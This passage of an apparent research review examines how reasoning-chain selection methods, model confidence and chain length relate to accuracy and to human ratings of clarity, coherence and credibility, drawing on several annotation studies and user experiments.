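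The shortest path may have done poorly because it spliced chains together, rather than because it was short. In the main results for GPT-4o-mini, a single ordinary chain was correct on 78.3% of MATH problems, so the shortest path through the network did worse than no selection. But Feng and colleagues found that shorter chains were more often correct in most of their models, and Leang and colleagues' most probable chains were shorter and more accurate. Those teams compared whole chains, each written in one run. The shortest path through a merged network can jump from one chain to another and skip whatever connected the steps, which would hurt accuracy and coherence. The experiment did not include the shortest whole chain, so it can't separate the effect of brevity from that of splicing.

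The maximum-confidence paths seem typically to have combined many near-certain steps with one or two very doubtful ones. Their confidence averages 0.93 with a standard deviation of 0.21, close to the maximum of about 0.26 for numbers between 0 and 1 with that average. For example, a twelve-step path with eleven steps at 0.99 and one at 0.23 would have about this average and standard deviation. The paper's text calls the 0.21 a variance, but the variance can't exceed 0.93 × 0.07, or about 0.065.

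How the researchers scored a path's confidence could explain this. Adding up the confidence of the steps would automatically favor longer paths, while averaging it could hide a weak step. Multiplying the steps' confidence or using the lowest value might have led to a different choice of path. The paper doesn't give the formula, so its result applies to one unspecified measure of confidence.

### Rewording the steps

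Zhang and colleagues also paraphrased reasoning steps to test whether the choice of path depends on superficial wording. Accuracy fell from 82.1% to 77.1% for the maximum-confidence path and from 83.9% to 81.5% for the skeleton. The final answer changed in 7.4% of cases for the maximum-confidence path and 2.9% for the skeleton. In their conference slides, they call the 2.9% a "drop", but the paper's description of it as a rate of changed answers fits the numbers better.

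A related test added random noise to the embeddings. The noise changed the network's features by 0.01 to 0.10, too little to erase the main loops, which typically lasted for 0.3 to 0.8 on the same scale.

The rewording test suggests that the skeleton is more stable than the maximum-confidence path, but it did not include the shortest or human-selected paths. The noise test did not compare the skeleton with any other path. Neither test involved readers, although rewording could easily change how clear a chain seems even if the answer stays the same.

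### Do confidence and length predict the ratings?

Zhang and colleagues do not report correlations between the signals and the ratings. The figures below come from a separate calculation on the paper's averages for the four paths. They are Pearson correlations, which use the values themselves instead of their ranks.

| Signal | Paths included | Clarity | Coherence | Credibility | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
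| Mean confidence | All four | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.76 | −0.59 |
| Mean confidence | Without the shortest | −0.99 | −0.99 | −0.92 | −0.98 |
| Steps | All four | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.65 | −0.67 |
| Steps | Without the shortest | −0.92 | −0.92 | −0.99 | −0.94 |
| Standard deviation | All four | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.33 | −0.95 |
| Standard deviation | Without the shortest | −0.97 | −0.97 | −1.00 | −0.98 |

Across all four paths, credibility correlates positively with confidence (0.76) and length (0.65), but this depends on the shortest path. Without it, the correlations are −0.92 and −0.99, which suggests that readers find longer and more confident chains less credible.

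The reversal happens because each correlation depends on a single unusual path. The shortest path has the lowest confidence, the fewest steps and the lowest credibility, so including it makes the trend positive. Without it, the trend is negative because the maximum-confidence path is longer, more confident and less credible than the human-selected path and the skeleton, which are similar to each other on these measures.

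Correlations this strong are also common by chance in such small sets. If two quantities are unrelated and follow a bell curve, four random pairs will have a correlation of at least 0.76 in either direction about 24% of the time, and at least 0.65 about 35% of the time. Three pairs will have a correlation as strong as −0.92 about 26% of the time, and one as strong as −0.99 about 11% of the time.

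The −0.95 correlation between standard deviation and conciseness just reaches the usual 5% threshold for significance, but the table has twelve four-path correlations, so one such result is unremarkable. The −1.00 correlation with credibility is meaningless because the human-selected path and the skeleton have the same standard deviation and credibility score. That leaves only two distinct points, which a straight line always fits perfectly.

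Accuracy matches credibility better than any of the three signals. Its correlation with credibility is 0.99 across all four paths and also 0.99 without the shortest. The annotators may have spotted wrong chains, known the right answers, or responded to something else that tends to accompany correctness. A system can't use accuracy to choose a path, because it has no access to the right answers. But accuracy may explain part of what looks like an effect of length. The shortest path was wrong on about a quarter of the problems and the skeleton on about a sixth, so annotators may have distrusted the shortest path because of its errors rather than its brevity.

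To find out whether length or confidence predicts the ratings of individual paths, researchers would need the score, length and confidence of every rated path, so that they could compare different paths for the same problem. Adding more selection rules would not be enough, because the results would still be averages for each rule.

### How reliable are the ratings?

The human-selected path has an unfair advantage in this comparison because people both chose and rated it. Its high scores show roughly what ratings to expect when people pick the path they like. Zhang and colleagues do not explain how people chose the path, what they were looking for, or whether the three annotators rated paths they had chosen themselves. If they did, they might have favoured their own picks. People did not choose the skeleton, so its near-identical scores are more impressive, provided that the annotators did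 not know which path was which. The paper doesn't say whether they knew.

The paper also doesn't report how many problems the annotators rated. If they rated 20, each average in the table would come from 60 scores, and a gap of 0.1 would be six points in total, which one annotator could produce by giving a 5 instead of a 4 on six problems. With thousands of problems, the same gap would be much less likely to be due to chance. The paper also never reports the promised alpha, which would help readers judge such small gaps by showing how closely the annotators agreed.

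The accuracy figures make the number of problems even harder to guess. The skeleton's 83.9% matches its accuracy in the paper's main results for GPT-4o-mini on MATH. The paper says it follows the official test sets, and the one for MATH has 5,000 problems. If the human-selected figures cover all of them, people chose routes through 5,000 networks of around 100 steps each, which would be an enormous job. If people chose routes for only a sample, their 83.6% and the skeleton's 83.9% may come from different problems, and the skeleton's 0.3-point lead would be little evidence that it is more accurate.

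An appendix describes the human evaluation differently. It lists the criteria as conciseness, logical coherence, necessity of steps and faithfulness to human reasoning practices, and omits clarity and credibility. It reports that annotators consistently preferred skeletons to high-confidence chains but gives no scores. The appendix may describe a separate evaluation, or it may describe the same one inaccurately.

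Other parts of the paper also disagree. Two tables report what happens when the researchers remove each part of the distance formula. The weights are identical, but the results differ:

| Part removed | Accuracy in the main text | Accuracy in the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.9% | 83.9% |
| Difference in meaning | 77.4% | 75.2% |
| Difference in position | 81.2% | 77.4% |
| Uncertainty | 83.5% | 82.6% |

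The last row matters most here because the uncertainty term lets the model's confidence influence the skeleton's shape. Removing the term lowers the skeleton's accuracy by 0.4 points in one table and 1.3 in the other, so confidence seems to contribute little, though how little is unclear from the paper.

The evidence that long-lived loops indicate correct answers varies too. In random pairs of one correct and one incorrect chain from MATH, the correct one has the longer-lived loops about 70% of the time, according to the main text. An appendix table gives 60%, and another, for the model DeepSeek-V3, gives 77%. All three figures are above 50%, but a system that relied on loops would perform quite differently depending on which figure is right.

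The ratings may still be right despite these problems. The large gaps, such as 2.9 versus 4.5 for coherence, probably reflect a difference most readers would notice. The gaps of 0.1 are too small to rank the skeleton against the human-selected path.

### Five chains agree on a false theorem

The problem in the paper's worked example is to find every positive whole number n for which n² + 1 divides n! (the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n). For example, n = 4 does not work, because 4² + 1 = 17 does not divide 4! = 24. The model wrote five chains, and all five ended with the answer that no n works. The skeleton had the same answer, which Zhang and colleagues present as the final one.

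The answer is wrong. For n = 18:

18² + 1 = 325 = 5² × 13

The product 18! includes 5, 10, 15 and 13, so it is divisible by 325, and the quotient is 19,699,611,402,240. Mathar (2006), an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, lists 18 as the first number that works. There are 2,082 such numbers up to 10,000, or about one in five.

The entry also gives a formula that produces infinitely many of them. If n = 2m², then n² + 1 splits into two factors:

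4m⁴ + 1 = (2m² + 2m + 1)(2m² − 2m + 1)

When m is 3, 8, 13 and so on, the first factor is a multiple of 5, so n² + 1 splits into three factors that are all smaller than n. For m = 8, n is 128 and n² + 1 is 5 × 29 × 113. All three factors appear in 128!, so n² + 1 divides it. For m = 3, n is 18 and the factors are 5, 5 and 13.

The chains went wrong by generalising from small cases. They tested no n above 8 and correctly found that every n they tested fails. They also gave two correct reasons why n² + 1 might not divide n!. It might have a prime factor larger than n, as when n = 6 and n² + 1 is the prime 37. Or it might need more copies of a prime than n! contains, as when n = 7, since 50 needs two 5s and 7! has only one. The chains then assumed that one of these obstacles always arises. One chain concludes that there are no solutions even though it describes the prime factors only as "often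 larger than n".

A reader could check every small case in the skeleton without finding a mistake. The skeleton does wrongly state that every prime factor of n² + 1 is one more than a multiple of 4. This fails for the prime 2, which divides 50, but the error is minor and unrelated to the wrong answer. To reject the conclusion, the reader would have to notice that the general claim is unproven, or try n = 18. Nobody published ratings for this skeleton, but it could plausibly score well for clarity and coherence because it gives the cases in order, then the general argument, then a clear conclusion.

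Agreement doesn't help either. All five chains give the same answer, so the agreement score is 1 and the answer entropy is 0, the best possible values. Merging the chains adds no independent evidence, because they all make the same unsupported leap. The method treats any point where chains meet as a sign of reliability, including the false conclusion these chains share.

The skeleton is also a composite that none of the five runs wrote. It includes both the claim about primes that are one more than a multiple of 4 and the argument about n = 7, but the only chain with the first doesn't contain the second. The skeleton covers more than some of the originals and looks more thorough, but it has the same gap as all of them.

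Elsewhere in the paper, Zhang and colleagues discuss failures caused by ambiguous questions, such as one about a film with both a Japanese and an American version, and by small numerical slips. For both, they recommend sampling a larger number of varied chains, such as ten. In the n² + 1 problem, extra chains would help only if at least one included a test of a large enough number or a challenge to the general claim, and if the method then gave that chain more weight than all the chains that agreed.

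## Annotation studies: rater agreement and automatic scores

Zhang and colleagues did not report how closely their three annotators agreed, so it is unclear whether the ratings were consistent enough for confidence or length to predict. Other researchers have found agreement ranging from moderate to almost none.

### Ten students and 36 causal chains

Allein, Pineda-Castañeda and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse*, asked language models to fill in the steps between a cause and an effect that people had linked in online arguments. One chain connects climate change to species at risk of extinction through ocean acidification, the death of shell-forming organisms, disrupted food webs and collapsing fish populations. Rating these chains is similar to rating a model's reasoning because raters have to decide whether each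 step follows from the last, although the chains are lists of events and not prose written while working out an answer.

Ten master's and doctoral students rated 36 chains written by o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. They gave yes/no ratings for integrity (whether the causal links hold) and coherence (whether each step follows naturally from the one before). Four students were supposed to judge each chain, but the numbers are inconsistent. The chains came in 18 pairs, so four students per pair would require 72 pair ratings, while ten students rating six pairs each could supply only 60.

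Allein and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which uses the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha, with 0 for chance-level agreement. Kappa was 0.084 for integrity and 0.035 for coherence, so the students agreed only slightly more than expected by chance.

The majority votes look much better. By majority, the students confirmed the integrity of 27 of the 36 chains and the coherence of 24, and Allein and colleagues conclude that the chains are logically coherent. The votes suggest that the students found the chains acceptable as a group, but they don't show which chains were better, because students who ignored the chains could have produced the same totals. If each student says yes 70% of the time regardless of the chain, at least three out of four will approve about 65% of the chains, or 23 to 24. At 75%, the expected total is about 27.

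The choice of chains may have contributed to the low agreement. All 36 came from the model that did best in the earlier tests, so they may have differed little in quality. The students also had different ideas of a good chain. When asked how their own chains would compare, some expected to write shorter and simpler ones, and others longer and more detailed ones. Students with such different expectations would probably also disagree about conciseness.

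Language models did no better at predicting the students' verdicts. For each cause and effect, the researchers had picked one chain that most models accepted and one that most models rejected. The students' majority verdict on integrity differed from the models' on half of the chains, as would be expected if the verdicts were unrelated. For example, all four students accepted the chain about ocean acidification, although nearly all the models rejected it. The test for models was stricter, because a model counted as accepting a chain only if it accepted every link and denied that any link worked in reverse.

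### Higher agreement on answers than on reasoning

Sousa, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *SpatialChain*, found more agreement when people rated reasoning about photographs. One question was whether there were kittens to the right of the bread to the right of the knife. Six annotators scored 198 chains from nine models, with two people scoring each chain independently. They followed a written rubric and saw the photograph, the question and the correct answer.

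The researchers also used an LLM judge, a language model that scores text in place of a human rater. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, saw a structured description of the objects in the photograph instead of the photograph itself. The table gives Spearman correlations.

| What they scored | Two people | Judge and one person | Judge and human consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer correctness | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
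| Faithfulness | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Completeness | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Faithfulness here means that the reasoning is grounded in what the photograph shows, which readers can check for themselves.

Raters agreed more about the answers than about the reasoning, probably because they only had to compare each answer with the correct one they were given. For faithfulness, they had to decide how much a chain must mention before it counts as grounded. The researchers also made agreement on faithfulness harder by deliberately including many chains that the judge had scored near 0.5. Raters are most likely to differ on such borderline cases, so agreement on a typical set of chains might be higher than 0.44.

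### How disagreement limits any signal

A simple model shows how much disagreement matters. Suppose each person's rating combines a judgment that all raters share with personal noise, and that the noise is independent from one person to the next. The correlation between two raters, R, then measures the reliability of one person's ratings. If a signal has a correlation of c with the shared judgment, its expected correlation with one person's ratings is:

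c × √R

Even a perfect signal, with c = 1, has an expected correlation of at most √R with a single rater's scores. For faithfulness in the photograph study, this limit is √0.443, or about 0.67. Averaging over k raters cancels some of the noise and raises the reliability to kR / (1 + (k − 1)R). With two raters, the reliability is 0.61 and the limit rises to 0.78.

The next table shows the results of these formulas for both studies, with kappa as a rough substitute for R, which is reasonable for yes/no votes. The last column shows how many raters per chain are needed for their average rating to reach a reliability of 0.8.

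| Rating | R | Ceiling with one rater | Ceiling with the study's raters | Raters needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence, causal chains | 0.035 | 0.19 | 0.36 (four) | 110 |
| Integrity, causal chains | 0.084 | 0.29 | 0.52 (four) | 44 |
| Completeness, photographs | 0.416 | 0.64 | 0.77 (two) | 6 |
| Faithfulness, photographs | 0.443 | 0.67 | 0.78 (two) | 5 |
| Answer correctness, photographs | 0.673 | 0.82 | 0.90 (two) | 2 |

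A perfect predictor of the students' shared view of coherence would be expected to correlate at only 0.36 with their average vote. With 36 chains, a correlation has to reach about 0.33 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the perfect predictor would fall short more than 40% of the time. A weak result in such a study would therefore be poor evidence that a signal doesn't track coherence.

Sousa and colleagues argue that no rater can exceed the agreement between people, and that their judge has reached this ceiling. But the ceiling is higher than the 0.44 correlation between two people, which includes the noise of both. A noise-free judge compared with one person could reach 0.67, and the actual judge reached 0.49. Dividing 0.49 by 0.67 gives an estimated correlation of 0.73 with the raters' shared judgment. The consensus figures also give 0.73 (0.57 divided by 0.78), assuming that the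 consensus is the average of two scores. Squaring 0.73 suggests that the judge's scores account for about half of the variation in what the raters share, so the judge is useful but could be much better.

### Where judges and readers part ways

Some of the judge's errors follow a pattern. In 56 of the 198 cases, it gave a chain a low faithfulness score while the annotators gave it a high one. Sousa and colleagues compared these chains with the ones the judge scored highly. The median length was almost the same, at 104 and 105 words, but the disputed chains mentioned fewer spatial relations (7.7 on average, compared with 10.4) and had fewer step markers. People who could see the photograph seem to have accepted reasoning that left some relations unstated, whereas the judge gave it lower scores. Developers who selected chains with this judge could end up with more explicit steps than readers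 need.

Agreement between two judges doesn't rule out a shared bias of this kind. The researchers repeated the scoring with GPT-5.6, and its faithfulness scores correlated with Claude's at 0.74, well above the 0.44 between two people. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first comes from the full test set and the second from the sample with extra borderline cases. GPT-5.6 was also much stricter than Claude. Among correct answers from Qwen3-VL-8B, it gave low faithfulness scores to 59% of the chains, compared with 26% for Claude.

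Both people and the judge gave low scores to some very short chains and to at least one very long one. Fourteen chains just restated the question as an answer. One of these, about a teddy bear, got 0.5 from the judge and an average of 0.30 from people. A 13,000-word chain kept reversing itself and stopped before reaching a conclusion. The judge gave it 0.2 and both annotators gave it 0. Sousa and colleagues conclude that length and grounding are unrelated, but these examples also fit a curve in which ratings peak at moderate lengths. Such a curve could have a correlation coefficient close to zero even if length mattered a great deal.

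### Four scores that mostly measure one thing

*Filtered Reasoning Score* grades models by the quality of their most confident chains. Nine open-weight models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, generated 16 chains for each problem in six question sets. For each model and question set, the researchers ranked the chains by confidence and kept the top 10%. GPT-4o-mini then scored a sample of these from 1 to 5 on faithfulness, utility, coherence and factuality. The final score is the average of these ratings after each is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so a chain rated 2, 2, 2 and 5 gets 0.44.

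Ratings of faithfulness, utility and coherence were nearly interchangeable, with Spearman correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 across the 54 combinations of model and question set. Ranking the models by faithfulness alone gave almost the same order as using all four ratings (correlation 0.994). Factuality correlated less strongly with the other three (0.35 to 0.61).

Some of this overlap comes from the rubric, under which the judge should deduct points from faithfulness for unjustified leaps and from coherence for missing connections. The baker's short chain, "84 − 60 = 24", could lose points on both because it doesn't explain the 84. The judge also sees the correct answer beforehand and gives all four ratings in one reply, so a general impression of the chain could affect every rating. The correlations are between averages, so they may hide individual chains with, for example, good coherence and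 poor utility.

Human ratings may overlap in the same way. In the comparison of four paths, the order was the same for clarity, coherence and credibility, apart from one tie. If readers mostly record an overall impression, a signal that predicts their coherence ratings may not specifically predict how well the steps connect.

Ten people checked the judge by rating 50 chains each on the same four scales, without seeing its scores. The Spearman correlation between human and judge ratings was 0.73 across 2,000 pairs, and 78% of pairs were within one point. Two raters who picked scores from 1 to 5 at random would be within one point 52% of the time, so the 78% shows less agreement than it might seem to.

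The correlation of 0.73 is more substantial. No two people rated the same chain, so the study couldn't measure human agreement. But under the simple noise model, a correlation of 0.73 with one person's ratings implies a reliability of at least 0.73², or 0.53, which is higher than for faithfulness in the photograph study. The chains probably differed more in quality, since they came from nine models whose average scores for their most confident chains ranged from 26 to 89 out of 100. People can more easily agree that a terrible chain is worse than a good one than agree on how to rank two decent ones. Path selection often requires comparing chains that one model wrote for the same problem, which is harder, and the 0.73 correlation doesn't show how well the judge would do that.

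### Does confidence pick better reasoning?

The same researchers tested whether a model's most confident chain was better than another of its chains for the same question. For 50 questions per combination of model and question set, GPT-4o-mini scored the most confident of the 16 chains and a random one from the rest. Since both chains answer the same question, differences in question difficulty can't explain the results. The table shows the scores converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

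| Model | Random chain | Most confident chain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 62.3 | 69.9 | +7.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 79.2 | 84.2 | +5.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.0 | 73.5 | +3.5 |
| Phi-4 | 76.5 | 78.7 | +2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.6 | 58.3 | −3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 74.4 | 70.9 | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.2 | 64.0 | −9.2 |
| Gemma-7B | 41.8 | 29.4 | −12.3 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 74.0 | 60.6 | −13.4 |

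Choosing the most confident chain improved quality for four models and reduced it for five. The average change was −2.6 points. The largest loss, for Phi-4-Reasoning, equals about half a point on the original 1-to-5 scale.

Repetition caused much of the trouble for Phi-4-Reasoning. In one example, the model was asked how many pages a person reads per day if a 249-page book takes three days. It correctly divided 249 by 3 to get 83, then repeated for about 8,600 characters that it would produce the final answer. Repeated words are easy to predict, so the chain ranked among the model's most confident. The judge gave it 5 for factuality but only 1 each for coherence and utility. Human readers would surely rate it poorly too, at least for conciseness.

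This problem does not show up in accuracy. Among the top 10% of chains by confidence, Phi-4-Reasoning and the 7B DeepSeek model had similar accuracy (79.3% and 77.1%) but different average quality scores (69.7 and 88.5).

The researchers tested a process reward model, which is trained to score each step of a solution, on four sets of maths problems. When it scored all the chains, it ranked Phi-4-Reasoning first despite its loops, because each repeated step was valid on its own. This ranking of the nine models had a correlation of only 0.15 with the ranking from the Filtered Reasoning Score. The correlation rose to 0.78 when the process reward model scored only the most confident chains.

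The Filtered Reasoning Score is more useful for deciding whether to trust a model's confidence at all. It had a correlation of 0.49 with the gain or loss from choosing the most confident chain, while accuracy did not correlate significantly with that gain or loss. Part of the score's correlation came from using GPT-4o-mini for both measurements, and it fell to 0.37 when Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the outcome. With GPT-4o-mini's scores, it fell to 0.31 after the researchers controlled for length, vocabulary and repetition. Length was only a control, so the result doesn't show whether longer chains got better or worse ratings.

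### What people prefer when they compare responses

*Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (Li, Ganti and colleagues, 2025) used human preferences to find out which qualities matter to readers. It drew on existing records in which people had picked the better of two chatbot responses, covering 1,367 maths and logic questions from Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chatbots, and 80 questions from the MT-Bench test. These were full responses from chatbots, including GPT-4 and the first version of Claude, rather than raw reasoning chains.

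Three language models scored the responses on 12 attributes, and three of the researchers scored a random sample. Li and colleagues then trained a model to predict people's choices from the attribute scores, and used SHAP to estimate how much each attribute contributed to the predictions. Four sets of scores and two datasets gave eight lists of the five most influential attributes. The table shows how often some of the attributes appeared in these lists. A negative effect means a higher score made people less likely to choose the response.

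| Attribute | Lists, out of 8 | Lists with a negative effect |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 8 | 0 |
| Completeness | 7 | 0 |
| Informativeness | 7 | 2 |
| Plausibility | 5 | 0 |
| Conciseness | 5 | 2 |
| Grammar | 0 | 0 |

Plausibility here means that a response sounds right whether or not it is true, so it is close to credibility. Plausibility appeared in all four lists for Chatbot Arena but in only one of the four for MT-Bench. Correctness had a more consistent influence, which fits the close match between accuracy and credibility in the comparison of four paths.

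When Gemini scored the responses, conciseness counted against a response on Chatbot Arena and in its favour on MT-Bench. Conciseness appeared in neither of the lists based on the researchers' own scores. People may prefer short answers to some questions and full ones to others, or the judges may disagree about what is unnecessary.

In this study, clarity is part of grammar, which was in none of the lists. Readers may still care about clarity, because chatbots rarely make grammatical mistakes, and an attribute that hardly varies can't explain many choices. Completeness also doesn't have to reduce clarity, since automatic scores for chains on grade-school maths problems show no systematic trade-off between clarity and informativeness.

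SHAP also works less well when attributes overlap. If correctness and plausibility usually rise together, SHAP has to divide the credit between them, and a small change in the data could alter the split. The order of the attributes within each list is therefore less reliable than the broad finding that people prefer correct and nearly complete responses. Li and colleagues also did not measure how closely their three human scorers agreed.

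### Confidence and length are still untested against readers

All four studies collected human judgments, but none of them reports how either confidence or length correlates with human ratings of individual chains.

| Study | Human judgments | Test of confidence | Test of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allein and colleagues | Yes/no votes on 36 chains | None against human votes | Against models' verdicts only |
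| Sousa and colleagues | Two ratings for each of 198 chains | None | Median lengths for some groups of chains |
| *Filtered Reasoning Score* | One rating for each of 500 chains, on four scales | Against correctness and LLM judges | Used only as a control |
| Li and colleagues | Choices between two responses, plus attribute scores | None | None, though judges scored conciseness |

Allein and colleagues gave their students pairs of chains of roughly equal length, which left little variation for testing the effect of length. They also compared each chain's length with the share of its links that language models accepted, and the direction of the relationship varied by model.

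A direct test would not have to be very large. Suppose the true correlation between length and readers' shared judgment is 0.3. If readers agree as much as raters in the photograph study did about faithfulness, a study with about 140 chains and two raters per chain would have an 80% chance of detecting the correlation. If they agree as little as the students did about coherence, the study would need almost 700 chains and four raters per chain for the same chance.

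The 198 chains in the photograph study are enough for a first test of length, and Sousa and colleagues have released the annotations. Seven of the nine models have open weights, so other researchers could also compute token probabilities for 154 of the chains. But typical chain length differs greatly between models. GPT-5.4's chains were a quarter as long as the reference chains, and InternVL3.5-8B's were seven times as long. A correlation across all the chains would therefore partly reflect what readers thought of each model. Within any one model, 22 chains are too few to reliably detect a correlation of 0.3.

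## Experiments that vary length and expressed certainty

Annotation studies can't easily separate the effects of a chain's length and the problem's difficulty, because nobody controlled how long each chain was. An experimenter can show different people shorter or longer texts for the same question, or change one sentence in a text, and measure whether people believe it more or do better on the task.

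Most of these experiments use explanations written for readers instead of raw reasoning chains. They measure belief and trust more often than clarity or conciseness, so they are relevant mainly to credibility among the four ratings.

### Longer explanations are more convincing

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people a question with a model's answer and asked for the probability that the answer was right. The answers came from three older models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. In the experiment on length, 179 people saw explanations in nine versions, combining three lengths with three degrees of certainty. The briefest version was a bare sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", with a median of 9 words. The short version added a reason and had 24 to 34 words, depending on the model, and the long version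 had 64 to 115. Each person saw a given question only once, and the researchers balanced the versions across people, so the questions were about equally hard at every length.

Belief rose from the bare sentence to the short explanation, and again from the short explanation to the long one. The Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the data are if there is an effect than if there is none, was over 100 for the first increase and 25 for the second.

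Longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC of their ratings (0.5 is chance) was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the bare sentence. The data were about four times as likely if the two lengths were equally useful as if they differed.

People unsurprisingly found the short explanation more believable than the bare sentence, since it adds a reason as well as words. Comparing the short and long explanations gives better evidence about length itself, though a long explanation can also contain more reasons. A longer version that only repeated the same reasons would have separated the effect of length from the effect of added reasons.

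*Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses "rationale" to mean a selection of words from a document. People guessed whether a film review was positive from 10% to 50% of its words. At 10%, they did no better with the model's selection than with random words (61% against 63%), and the gains began to level off at around 40%. The experiment tested how much of a document people need to see, so it provides little evidence about how long reasoning should be.

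### Bare answers, summaries and full traces

In the largest experiment on reasoning traces, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026, *Explaining Too Much?*) gave 559 people ten logic problems in the style of the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with a chatbot beside each problem. Participants had to consult the chatbot at least once per problem and could ask it anything else they liked. One group saw only the chatbot's answers, another saw a summary of the reasoning with the answer, and a third saw the full trace first and had to press a button to reveal the answer.

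The researchers picked problems on which the models got five out of ten right, so anyone who copied the chatbot every time would score 5. After the last problem, participants estimated their scores. The final two columns below give the difference from the answer-only group in standard deviations (Cohen's d), where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium. Fernandes and colleagues report the values for problems solved, and the others are calculated from their averages and standard deviations.

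| Measure | Answer only | Full trace | Summary | d, full trace | d, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 | −0.54 | −0.05 |
| Own estimate of that score | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 | −0.01 | 0.10 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Trust, 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Hedonic appeal, −3 to 3 | 0.73 | 1.32 | 1.31 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

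Full reasoning traces and summaries both raised trust and hedonic appeal (how interesting, exciting and novel people found the chatbot), but neither improved scores. People who saw full traces solved fewer problems than people who saw summaries (d = −0.48) or only the answers.

Fernandes and colleagues emphasise that the full-trace group overestimated its performance the most. This happened because the group scored lower but gave the same estimates as everyone else. Its score was 0.72 problems lower than the answer-only group's, and its overestimate was 0.70 problems larger.

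On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated full traces slightly higher than summaries for whether the reasoning matched the answer (80.6 against 76.9), which is close to a rating of coherence. They also rated full traces as more useful, though that difference could be due to chance. A developer who chose between the two formats based on these ratings would have picked full traces, even though that format had the lower scores.

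Participants' comments may help explain this. In the full-trace group, 35% described using the chatbot as their main source of answers, compared with 28% in the summary group. In the full-trace group, 21% said they worked out their own answer first and then compared it with the chatbot's, compared with 29% in the summary group. About one in ten found the full traces a burden, and one person asked the chatbot to "dumb it down". The percentages are based on what people said they did, and the differences between groups are modest.

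The drop in scores has a serious confound. The full traces came from gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, while the answers and summaries in the other groups came from GPT-5, whose full traces OpenAI doesn't release. Both models got five of the ten problems right, so neither was more accurate. But gpt-oss-20b may have argued for its wrong answers more persuasively, or confused people who would otherwise have reasoned well. The button is another difference between the groups. Fernandes and colleagues think it should have helped, because it gave people time to form their own view before seeing the answer, but they didn't test its effect separately.

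The comparison between summaries and bare answers avoids both problems, because GPT-5 produced both and neither had a button. In that comparison, the reasoning raised trust and appeal but did not change scores.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used a single model, DeepSeek R1, to answer problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. People with a high-school education judged whether each answer was right. Half the answers were wrong. People judged 53.8% of answers correctly when they saw no reasoning, 56.2% with a summary and 60.4% with the full trace, the reverse of the order the LSAT scores would suggest.

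With only 25 people per group, each judging eight answers, a gap of 6.6 points could easily be chance. Full traces raised acceptance of right answers from 60% to 75% and left acceptance of wrong answers at 54%. These figures show extra persuasion only for correct answers, although Palod and colleagues conclude that traces persuade people whether or not the answer is correct. People also found full traces less helpful than summaries for understanding the model's reasoning (56.5% of cases versus 64%).

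### Is there a best length for catching errors?

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for a middle length that helps people most. They asked 24 professionals to judge 15 outputs from GPT-5. Each output answered a critical-thinking question with a step-by-step analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion. In seven of them, the researchers had made the conclusion wrong without changing the reasoning before it. The outputs ran from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers sorted them into thirds by length. The table shows a statistical model's estimates of how often people judged the outputs correctly, with 95% confidence intervals.

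| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong conclusion | 25% (13–42) | 54% (36–71) | 31% (17–49) |
| Right conclusion | 72% (53–85) | 81% (72–88) | 80% (54–93) |

When the conclusion was wrong, people caught it about twice as often if the reasoning was medium length than if it was short or long. The intervals around these estimates are wide. A rough calculation from them, treating the estimates as independent, gives a p-value of about 0.02 for medium against short and 0.07 for medium against long. A hump-shaped pattern requires both a rise from short to medium and a fall from medium to long, and the evidence for the fall is weaker.

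A bigger problem is that each question came with an output of only one length. The seven wrong outputs were spread over three length groups, so at least one group had two or fewer. If the medium group happened to include a question where the false conclusion obviously contradicted the reasoning, the table would look much the same even if length had no effect. Friedman and colleagues accounted for differences in question difficulty in their statistical model, but no model can fully separate the effect of length from that of the question when each question has only one length. They recommend that future experiments use short, medium and long versions with the same content.

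The planted errors were also unusual because a reader could catch them by noticing that the last line contradicted the analysis. Some readers did, including one who wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". A mistake in the middle of a chain, such as "7 × 12 = 86", would test something different, and extra length might hide it better.

### Belief rises and levels off, but accuracy has no agreed shape

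| Experiment | Lengths compared | Belief or trust as length grows | Accuracy as length grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues | About 9, 30 and 100 words | Rises | Flat |
| Fernandes and colleagues | Answer, summary, full trace | Rises, then flat | Flat, then falls |
| Palod and colleagues | Answer, summary, full trace | Share of answers accepted: 57%, 59%, 65% | Rises, within chance |
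| Friedman and colleagues | 42 to 150 words, in thirds | Not measured separately | Humped for wrong outputs |

The experiments broadly agree that people find an answer more convincing when it comes with some reasoning, and somewhat more convincing still when the explanation grows to around 100 words. On the LSAT problems, people trusted the answer no more with a full trace than with a summary. No experiment has tested a single model across the whole range from one sentence to thousands of words, so the length at which belief stops rising is unknown, and belief could fall for very long chains.

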